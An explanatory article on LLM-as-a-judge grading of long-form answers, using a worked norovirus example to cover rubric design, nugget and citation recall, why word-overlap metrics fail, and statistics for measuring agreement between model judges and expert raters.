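# Grading answers with a language model for fluency, accuracy and evidence recall, and how far the grades match expert raters

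## What is graded, by whom, and why word matching is not enough

In grading with a language model, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", a model scores a written answer, usually another model's, against written criteria. Researchers and developers use this method mostly for long answers to open questions, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about a disease, a contract or a period of history. These answers have no single correct wording, so a program cannot grade them by looking them up in an answer key. People who know the subject can grade them, but slowly. The experts hired for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) needed 15 to 30 minutes to compare two answers to one question. A language model needs seconds, but it is difficult to find out whether its grades match an expert's.

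### The parts of a grading system

A grading system starts with a question and an answer, which may cite sources such as web pages or passages from a document collection. Many systems also have a reference answer, which the test's designers accept as correct and may or may not show to the grader. The rubric is a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each one. A criterion is a single quality or requirement that receives its own grade.

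The judge is the language model that applies the rubric. An expert rater is a person who grades the same answers so that researchers can compare the two sets of grades. Expert raters have professional or trained knowledge of the subject or of grading, but not always both. A physician knows medicine but may never have applied a rubric, while the professional assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grade answers on whatever topic comes up. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of answers to public health questions, used the model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and had human reviewers grade by the same criteria, including completeness and factual consistency.

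Take an invented case. The question is: when may someone return to work after norovirus, the stomach infection also known as the winter vomiting bug? The rubric lists three key facts, a key fact being a single fact that a good answer should contain:

- Stay away until 48 hours after symptoms stop (vital).
- Wash hands with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus (vital).
- Do not prepare food for others (useful).

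An answer without a vital fact is not a good answer; a useful fact improves an answer that could do without it. The system under test replies:

> You can return 24 hours after symptoms stop. Hands need washing with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus [1]. Most people recover within two or three days [2].

The numbers in brackets stand for two web pages that the answer cites.

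The key facts follow British guidance. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) tells people to stay off work and avoid preparing meals for others until 48 hours after symptoms have stopped (*Norovirus*, 2025). It also warns that alcohol-based sanitisers do not kill the virus, and says people usually recover fully in two to three days. The National Health Service (NHS) agrees about work and hand gel on its page *Norovirus (vomiting bug)*.

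American advice varies more. *How to Prevent Norovirus*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), applies the 48-hour wait to preparing food and caring for others, and says, more mildly, that sanitiser "does not work well". The City of Alexandria's *How Can I Help to Prevent Norovirus?* sets a wait of 24 hours for most workers and 72 hours for food handlers and healthcare and daycare staff. A grader who relied on that page alone could therefore accept the answer's first sentence. A rubric writer must choose an authority, and here it is the British one. The answer reads well, but by that standard it contains an error and omits something.

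### Fluency, accuracy and evidence recall

Fluency is how well formed and readable a text is, regardless of whether it is true. One rubric comes from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers. It scores fluency from 1 to 3 based on grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. A grader can apply that scale to the norovirus answer without knowing anything about norovirus.

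Accuracy can mean that an answer is true or that it matches a reference answer. The two usually coincide. *DREAM* (2026), a framework for grading AI-written research reports, uses the first meaning and counts a claim as correct if it is true of the outside world, whether or not a citation supports it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses the second and compares each response with a "ground truth answer". Comparing answers with a reference is far easier to automate, but any mistake in the reference carries over into the grade. It also leaves some true statements ungraded. For example, the norovirus answer is right about recovery time, but none of the three key facts mentions it.

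Evidence recall is how much of the required evidence the answer supplies, where "evidence" can mean either the facts the answer should contain or the sources that should back it up. Key-fact recall is the share of key facts that appear in the answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's sentences that their cited sources support. A reply that stated all three norovirus facts and cited nothing would have perfect key-fact recall and zero citation recall, while a single well-sourced sentence about soap would have perfect citation recall but miss two of the three facts. Support from a source also doesn't make a sentence true. A reply that cited Alexandria's page for the 24-hour rule would have real support for a claim that British guidance contradicts.

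Many systems search a document collection and then write an answer from what they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Retrieval recall is the share of the relevant material that the search finds, so it measures the search and not the answer. It still affects the answer, because the writing model must supply whatever the search misses from memory or leave it out. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages covered only 56.8% of the accepted answers.

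Good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer either. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, replaced the passages their system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. When volunteers compared the answers, 40% of their choices favoured those written from real search results, 33% favoured those written from random text, and the rest were ties. The retrieved passages therefore had little influence on what the system wrote.

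### Why counting shared words fails

Before language models could grade, researchers compared strings of text. The strictest method, exact match, gives credit only if the answer is identical to an accepted one. It suits short answers but is harsh even on those. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading comprehension test, scored human answers against other people's answers to the same questions, ignoring punctuation and articles, and only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" in place of "monsoon trough". The same answers scored 86.8% on a more lenient measure that counts overlapping words.

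Two paragraphs almost never match exactly, so researchers borrowed a tool from the evaluation of summaries to grade long answers. Lin (2004) proposed ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a text shares with human-written summaries. One variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In the norovirus case, any count of shared words can score a wrong answer far above a correct one. Suppose the reference answer is "You can return 48 hours after symptoms stop." A system that writes "You can return 24 hours after symptoms stop" matches seven of the eight words, all in the right order, but gets the number of hours wrong. Another system writes "Stay off work until two full days have passed without vomiting or diarrhoea", which is correct but has no word in common with the reference.

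The same weakness appears in real data. Krishna and colleagues used ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where a question has about 12 human answers on average. Their deliberately uninformative baseline, which repeated each question five times as its answer, scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L. RAG, a well-known retrieval system of the time, scored 16.1, and the longest human answer, measured against the other human answers, scored 21.2. Their own system scored 24.4, higher than the human answer, yet volunteers who compared the two directly preferred the human one by 68% to 14%. Longer outputs raise the score, and so do names copied from the question. A question such as "What causes traffic?" also has many good answers that barely overlap.

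Word matching remains common despite the evidence against it. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) described most evaluations of long answers as relying on matching strings or short word sequences.

### What experts look for in a long answer

Xu and colleagues asked more broadly whether any automatic score then in use could stand in for an expert. They hired experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In some pairs people wrote both answers, and in others the language model GPT-3 wrote one. For each pair, the expert chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph justifying the choice, for a total of 260 judgments.

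The researchers then checked how often ten automatic metrics picked the same answer as the experts. The table gives some of the results, along with three simple baselines. BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference. The last metric is a version of GPT-3 that the researchers trained on thousands of human choices between answers.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with the experts' choice |
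|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 50% |
| BERTScore | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% |
| BLEURT | 62% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 68% |
| GPT-3 trained on human choices | 69% |
| Another expert | 80% |

No metric came close to the agreement between experts, and the best did about as well as measuring length. With only 129 pairs, or 109 for the metrics that need a reference, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But the gap between ROUGE and a second expert is well outside that margin. None of the ten metrics was a language model following a written rubric, so the result is evidence against the older metrics but does not test modern judges of that kind. *LFQA-E* (2024) later tested 17 metrics in a similar way and again found failures.

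The experts also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. It could not be measured in chemistry, law and computing, which had only one expert each. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to experts weighing qualities differently, not to carelessness. A single verdict on which answer is "better" does not show how each expert weighed those qualities.

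The experts' written justifications suggest which qualities decided their preferences. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of them alongside 50 from non-expert workers who had compared answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. Experts mentioned factual correctness 36 times and non-experts 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 cases for experts and 6 for non-experts. One expert, comparing answers on why people go bald on top, preferred the one that covered both hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave a single theory, but added that both had missed genetics. Ease of understanding was the most frequent deciding factor in both groups. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions. Still, the qualities that experts named correspond fairly well to fluency, accuracy and key-fact recall, and Xu and colleagues concluded that evaluators should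 grade such qualities separately instead of giving an overall score.

### How the criteria came apart

The idea of grading content separately from presentation is older than language models. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, by Voorhees, describes a pilot for the 2003 question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's series of shared tests for search and question-answering systems. Assessors graded replies to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", at first giving each reply one score for content and another for organization, both from 0 to 10. The organization score worked badly because assessors interpreted it differently and it tended to rise and fall with the content score.

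In a second round, the assessors listed the facts a good definition needs, which TREC calls nuggets, marked which were vital, and checked each reply for them. This time, two assessors working separately ranked the eight competing sets of replies almost identically. TREC used this method for definition questions that year. NIST's *Proceedings* (2003) record that TREC evaluated those questions separately from list questions and questions with short factual answers.

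Citations became a concern once language models began to write their own sentences and attach sources to them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people grade four such commercial search engines on fluency, usefulness and citations. The responses were generally fluent and seemed useful, but the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Usefulness and the correctness of individual citations were negatively correlated, which a single grade would have hidden. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because systems that copied closely from web pages cited them correctly but included material the user had not asked for.

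A month later Gao and colleagues automated the separation in ALCE, a benchmark with 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. It scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately. They measured fluency with MAUVE, which statistically compares machine-written with human-written text. The method for scoring correctness depended on the data set. For some questions a program searched the response for the accepted short answers, so word matching kept a limited role. For open "how" and "why" questions a model checked whether the response implied certain claims. The same model scored citation quality by checking whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

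To show why all three scores were necessary, Gao and colleagues tried to game them by submitting the first passage from the search as the answer, citing the passage itself. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the fluency score was low. When they cut the passage to its first two sentences, the citation scores stayed high but correctness fell. The test makes a good case for separate scores, but a weaker case for using MAUVE to measure fluency. The full passage scored low on MAUVE because it was much longer than a human answer, which isn't what most readers mean by poor fluency. Gao and colleagues themselves used MAUVE mainly as a sanity check.

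ALCE's "correctness" also combines whether the answer is accurate with whether it covers everything of interest. The norovirus answer is both inaccurate and incomplete, for different reasons, and a developer could not tell from one number which fault to repair. More recent rubrics tend to separate the two. The DRACO rubrics, which *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) applies to long research answers, have separate criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality.

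TREC has returned to grading answers by nuggets, and now uses language models for much of the process. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) have a model list the key facts and look for them in each answer by meaning, so a fact can count as present even if the answer shares no words with it. They leave fluency and citation support to other tests. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the track's 2025 edition in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The organisers assessed the relevance of retrieved documents, coverage of key facts and citation support in three separate steps, and compared the automatic labels with human ones.

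## How agreement with experts is measured

To test whether a judge's grades match an expert's, researchers have both grade the same answers. The same grades can look excellent or poor depending on the statistic and the standard of comparison.

### Running a validation study

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026), for example, Zhao, Yang and colleagues had models interpret laboratory reports. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each report, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether an answer met each criterion.

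To test the judge, the researchers first drew three reports at random from each of 53 diseases or conditions and took one model's answers to those 159 reports, which gave 1,296 criterion-level decisions. Random sampling keeps researchers from choosing clear-cut cases, and drawing equally from each condition keeps the common ones from dominating.

Three senior physicians then graded every criterion, using the same inputs as the judge. None had helped write the criteria, and none could see the others' grades or the judge's. Seeing those grades might have influenced their own and inflated the agreement.

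Researchers then settle disputes among the experts. Three people making yes-or-no decisions always produce a majority, which Zhao and colleagues used as the reference label. Two experts can deadlock, so they need a third person or a discussion. Smaller panels are cheaper, though, and *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used two physicians, 50 cases and 292 criteria. Researchers should keep the individual grades, because the settled label doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

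The last step is to calculate the agreement statistic and its interval, which shows how far the figure might move with a different sample. If a judge matches the experts on 88% of 100 unrelated answers, the 95% interval extends about six points either way. With 1,000 answers, it extends about two. But criteria for the same answer are related, since one muddled answer can cause several errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 159 reports from the sample 5,000 times, allowing repeats and keeping all decisions about a report together, and recalculated the agreement each time. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

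An interval applies only to the kind of answer in the sample. All 159 answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the study doesn't show how well the judge grades answers from other models.

### Agreement, kappa and macro-F1

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that South Korea's National Fire Agency had already answered about the country's fire-safety rules. GPT-4o judged each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the agency's reply.

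To check the judge, two of the paper's authors graded answers that GPT-4o itself had written. They were not outside experts, but they could consult the official reply and the relevant law. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.88, though this figure does not measure their agreement with the judge.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
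| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that receive the same grade from both sides:

> agreement = 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two unrelated graders would reach if each kept their own overall pass rate:

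> kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the judge passes 62.1% of answers and the humans pass 72.0%, so by chance both would pass 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of them and both would fail 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%. Expected agreement is therefore 55.3%, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

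Macro-F1 scores each grade separately and takes the plain average, so the rarer grade counts as much as the common one. For either grade:

> F1 = 2 × (both gave this grade) / (2 × (both gave this grade) + all disagreements)

F1 is 122.4 / (122.4 + 11.7) = 0.91 for "correct" and 54.2 / (54.2 + 11.7) = 0.82 for "incorrect". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.87. It is not corrected for chance, and a coin-flipping judge would score about 0.5 if half the answers were good. A macro-F1 of 0.87 in one study therefore does not show better agreement than a kappa of 0.74 in another.

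The table also shows the direction of the errors, which none of these statistics does. The judge was stricter than the humans, rejecting 15% of the answers they accepted and accepting 3% of those they rejected. The humans agreed with 99% of its "correct" verdicts and 72% of its "incorrect" ones, so a developer could reasonably trust its passes and recheck its failures. Chae and colleagues found that the excess strictness mostly arose where the agency's reply was short, because the judge penalised answers that gave more detail than the reference.

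Percentage agreement is most misleading when nearly all answers deserve the same grade. If experts pass 90 of 100 answers, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time. So does a judge that correctly fails five of the ten bad answers but also fails five good ones.

| Invented judge | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Catches half of the bad answers | 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 |

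The judge that passes everything cannot identify any bad answers, yet the two judges have the same percentage agreement. Its expected agreement is also 90%, because a grader that passes every answer matches the experts whenever they pass one, so its kappa is zero. Zhao and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main statistic for a similar reason, as their answers failed more criteria than they met. Any statistic is less reliable when a sample has very few bad answers, because one or two changed grades can greatly change kappa or macro-F1.

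### Scores on a scale, and rankings

Many rubrics use a scale instead of pass or fail. Exact agreement is too harsh a measure for these, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale gave the same score as a panel of five experts on 66.7% of items and was within one level on 98.5%. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.84.

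Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and negative values mean more disagreement than chance would produce. Alpha works with ordered scales and any number of raters. It can also be calculated with missing grades, which makes it useful when each expert has time to grade only some of the answers.

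Kendall's tau measures only how well two graders agree on the order of items. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of items that both graders put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a judge that reverses two pairs relative to the experts has a tau of (34 − 2) / 36, or 0.89.

Alpha and tau can differ widely because alpha also depends on where on the scale the grades fall. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared judges with experts on 1,600 summaries. The median expert score for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of them, so a judge that always gave a 5 would match the experts 86% of the time without ranking any summary above another. Gemma 3 matched the experts on only 13% of summaries, mostly because it gave lower scores. Its tau was still 0.25,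 which means its ranking of the summaries partly agreed with the experts' ranking.

### Single answers and whole systems

Item-level agreement is how closely the model and the experts match in grading single answers, and system-level agreement is how closely they match in ranking the systems that wrote those answers. Rankings can agree well even when single grades do not, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers.

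Suppose experts pass 70% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's. A judge that gets 30% of its grades wrong at random would pass about 58% of A's answers and 54% of B's. Its kappa with the experts would be below 0.4 for either system, but with enough answers it would still rank A above B.

Errors that favour one system do not cancel out. A more careful judge might grade 100 answers from each system and make only 11 mistakes, all of them passing bad answers from B. It would agree with the experts on 94.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.87, but would wrongly rank B above A because it passed 71 of B's answers and 70 of A's.

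*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports such a reversal in search evaluation. Language-model judges were biased enough toward search systems built on language models to rank them above "oracle" rankers that did better by human judgments.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same data. Five judges regraded 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The reference for each comparison was therefore one user's vote rather than an expert's grade.

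| Judge | Item level: kappa with user votes | System level: tau over nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Two judges nearly reproduced the users' ranking despite low item-level agreement, so poor individual grades can still produce a good ranking, though they don't always. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The kappas are also low partly because the reference is users' votes, and even an excellent judge would disagree with a user who voted oddly.

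Rankings of very few systems provide even weaker evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Autorubric* that two judges put three research systems in the same order, although the kappa between their grades on single criteria was only 0.53. Three systems have six possible orders, so two judges ranking at random would agree one time in six.

The level of agreement that matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two models can rely on system-level agreement if the models resemble those in the validation study. A clinic that wants to block wrong answers before patients see them needs item-level agreement, as does a developer selecting individual answers for training.

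If a judge's absolute scores are to be published, it must match the experts in strictness, and a judge can rank correctly without doing so. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClinConsensus* on answers to Chinese medical questions. GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Even so, when GPT-5.1 and a judge trained on physicians' grades each ranked 11 models, four models appeared in both top fives.

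### Experts as the yardstick

Experts do not agree perfectly with one another, so researchers compare the judge's agreement with experts to the agreement between experts on the same answers. For *DeepSurvey* (2026), a system that writes surveys of research literature, kappa averaged 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts. The judge therefore agreed with experts slightly less than they agreed with each other.

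Agreement with experts should be measured with a statistic that penalises the errors that matter. A judge that scores every answer one point too high correlates perfectly with the human raters but never gives the same grade. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language-model judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human grades. Only 27 also passed a comparison based on kappa, where the human average was 0.80.

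A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, although some researchers treat expert-expert agreement as an upper limit. Suppose three experts each grade 80% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each expert 80% of the time and with their majority vote about 90% of the time.

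*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a formal version of this reasoning. If one expert being right never makes another less likely to be right, the experts' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each expert's perfect agreement with themselves. In the example, the limit is 89%, so a judge more accurate than that would be better than the average expert. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates upper bounds from human agreement across many grading tasks but warns that models may exceed them.

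In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge graded the same 168 images. The judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.53 between pairs of people. Its kappa with the four people's majority vote was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people.

That last comparison favors the judge, because the judge was compared with a majority vote and each person only with other individuals. A majority vote smooths out individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer test compares each person with the pooled grades of the others. In the same study, the judge was still ahead on this test, but by less. Its grades had a correlation of 0.70 with the mean of all four people's grades, while each person's grades had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the mean of the other three.

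He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this fairer test to three sets of grades in software engineering, such as ratings of how well a summary describes a piece of code. They held out each rater in turn and compared that person's grades with the median of the rest. Overall, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out humans.

Part of the judges' apparent advantage over humans on items where the humans disagreed came from how the items were chosen. Picking items on which certain people disagree guarantees low agreement among those people, but the judge's ratings did not affect the selection. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place on the code summaries, that human appeared to have the same advantage.

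When experts hardly agree with each other, a judge can exceed their level of agreement without being very good. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average rank correlation between pairs of 16 experts was only 0.16, while the judge had a tau of 0.61 with the mean of their scores. The higher figure is plausible because averaging the scores of 16 people removes much of their individual noise.

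### Rules for accepting a judge

Zhao and colleagues set an explicit rule for how close agreement must be. They scored each physician against a reference built from the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. The comparison is fairer than most because each physician, like the judge, was in effect scored against a majority of three. Where the other two physicians agreed, they would have outvoted any third.

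The judge was acceptable if it met either of two conditions:

- Its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores.
- Its 95% interval included the physicians' mean.

The judge scored 0.930, with an interval from 0.915 to 0.945, and the physicians averaged 0.904. The judge's interval lay entirely above the physicians' mean, so it passed on the lower-quartile condition. A smaller sample makes the interval condition easier to satisfy because it widens the interval, so a mediocre judge could pass in a study with very few answers.

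Agreement also varied between criteria, which the overall figure does not show. On the criteria for applying medical evidence to the patient, the judge's macro-F1 fell to 0.848 and the physicians' to 0.801. Because the physicians' own kappas for those criteria were as low as 0.48, Zhao and colleagues did not conclude that the judge was better on them.

The alternative annotator test turns the same question into a formal statistical procedure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge is as good a choice as recruiting another human. The test needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items, and it proceeds as follows:

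1. Leave out one rater. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance, epsilon, from the rater's figure, because human grades cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
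4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced figure. If so, the judge "wins" against that rater.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that over 100 answers the judge and an expert tie on 80, the judge does better on 8 and the expert does better on 12. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 88% of answers, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With an allowance of 20 points, the judge wins easily despite being slightly worse. The test is therefore lenient for experts, and a judge that passes is good enough for its price but may still be worse than an expert.

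Even so, judges often failed when Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten data sets. Without worked examples in the prompt, none passed on SummEval, a set of expert-graded summaries. In separate tests of each criterion, most of the models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and factual consistency. Some also passed on the whole set after seeing four worked examples. Each result therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and criterion.

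The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set margin. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by a tenth. If alpha among the humans is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

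With one standard prompt, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One data set, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers. On that data set, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

However, the allowance grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, a judge that graded at random began to pass the test once alpha among the humans dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend running the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

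## How a language model turns a rubric into a score

Agreement statistics require numbers, but a language model produces text. Someone has to decide which grades the model can choose from and how a program combines them into a score. Both decisions affect how closely the score matches a human's.

### A single grading call

To grade an answer, a program sends the judge model one prompt and reads the reply. The prompt usually contains the question, the answer, one or more criteria and instructions on the format of the reply. Many prompts also include a reference answer or a few graded examples.

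*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) includes a complete prompt of this kind. The judge receives the user's instruction, the correct answer, the response and descriptions of five levels. A response unrelated to the correct answer gets 0, a moderately relevant one with inaccuracies gets 2, one with minor omissions gets 3, and a completely accurate one gets 4. The levels mix accuracy with completeness, so a response that covers everything but contains one small error doesn't clearly fit any of them.

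Grading one criterion at a time avoids this problem. For the norovirus answer, an invented prompt might read:

> Question: When may someone return to work after norovirus?
>
> Answer: You can return 24 hours after symptoms stop. Hands need washing with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus. Most people recover within two or three days.
>
> Criterion: The answer tells people to stay away until 48 hours after symptoms stop.
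>
> Reply with a verdict (met, not met or cannot assess) and a one-sentence reason.

The judge might reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read:

> {"verdict": "not met", "reason": "The answer gives 24 hours instead of 48."}

Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software turns a verdict of "not met" into a 0 and stores the language model's reason so that people can check the grade later. It calls the model separately for each criterion, partly because criteria graded together can affect one another. If the model replies that it cannot assess a criterion, the user's settings determine whether the software skips that criterion, counts it as zero or gives partial credit. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the reasons may be rationalisations, so a sensible reason does not prove that the verdict is right.

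When a model's reply did not fit the required format, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, repeated the request up to three times and then discarded the reply. When a score fell between two levels of the rubric, Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, rounded it to the nearest level. Rounding can inflate agreement, because a 1.7 from one judge and a 2.3 from another both become 2, but it changed only one of Lin's 3,456 grades.

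An empty answer is an easy way to test a grading prompt, because it should earn nothing and trigger no penalty. Gumus (2026) ran this test in *EvidenceAgentBench* on a rubric for questions about medical treatments. On 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal to answer and applied a penalty. Gumus reworded the penalty to require an explicit refusal, and the empty answer then met none of the 745 criteria.

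### Yes or no, three levels or five

A yes-or-no verdict suits a requirement with a clear threshold, such as that an answer must contain the 48-hour rule. But it can't record partial success. If an answer advises waiting "two days" without making clear when the two days begin, a three-level scale could record it as partly meeting the criterion. Five levels suit qualities that vary by degree, such as fluency, but the more levels there are, the harder it is to define the boundary between adjacent ones.

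Exact agreement usually falls as the number of levels rises. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 100 invented chatbot conversations. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference grade 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria it matched 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Kappa, however, was higher for naturalness, one of the graded criteria, than for factual accuracy (0.72 versus 0.64), but the researchers used quadratic-weighted kappa for naturalness, which penalizes near misses less. A language model also wrote the reference grades, so these figures do not measure agreement with people.

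Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, compared language-model judges with people. They collected 101 requests for research, on topics from business planning to history, and had people write 2,593 criteria for grading the reports. Three commercial research systems answered every request. Nine expert annotators and three judges then decided whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion.

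| Judge | Macro-F1, three levels | Macro-F1, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56–0.57 | 0.72–0.76 |

The ranges cover the three research systems. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones.

The advantage of yes-or-no grading is smaller than it looks. Sharma and colleagues obtained the yes-or-no figures by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed all disagreements between those two grades. Fewer categories also make it easier to agree by chance. If all grades were equally common, a judge that guessed would have a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the averages become roughly 0.46 for yes-or-no grading and 0.32 for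 three levels, so yes-or-no grading is still ahead, but by less. The three systems ranked in the same order with either method.

### Using the judge's uncertainty

Judges that grade on a 1 to 5 scale produce many ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one grade, such as 3, often dominated, and that models gave whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. Their solution uses information that the printed grade leaves out. Before a language model writes a grade, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, including each grade. G-Eval multiplies every grade by its probability and adds the results:

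> score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose a judge grades two answers for fluency. A grade of 3 is the most likely for both, but the other probabilities differ.

| Invented answer | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Most likely grade | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.10 + 1.80 + 1.40 = 3.3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.70 + 1.80 + 0.20 = 2.7 |

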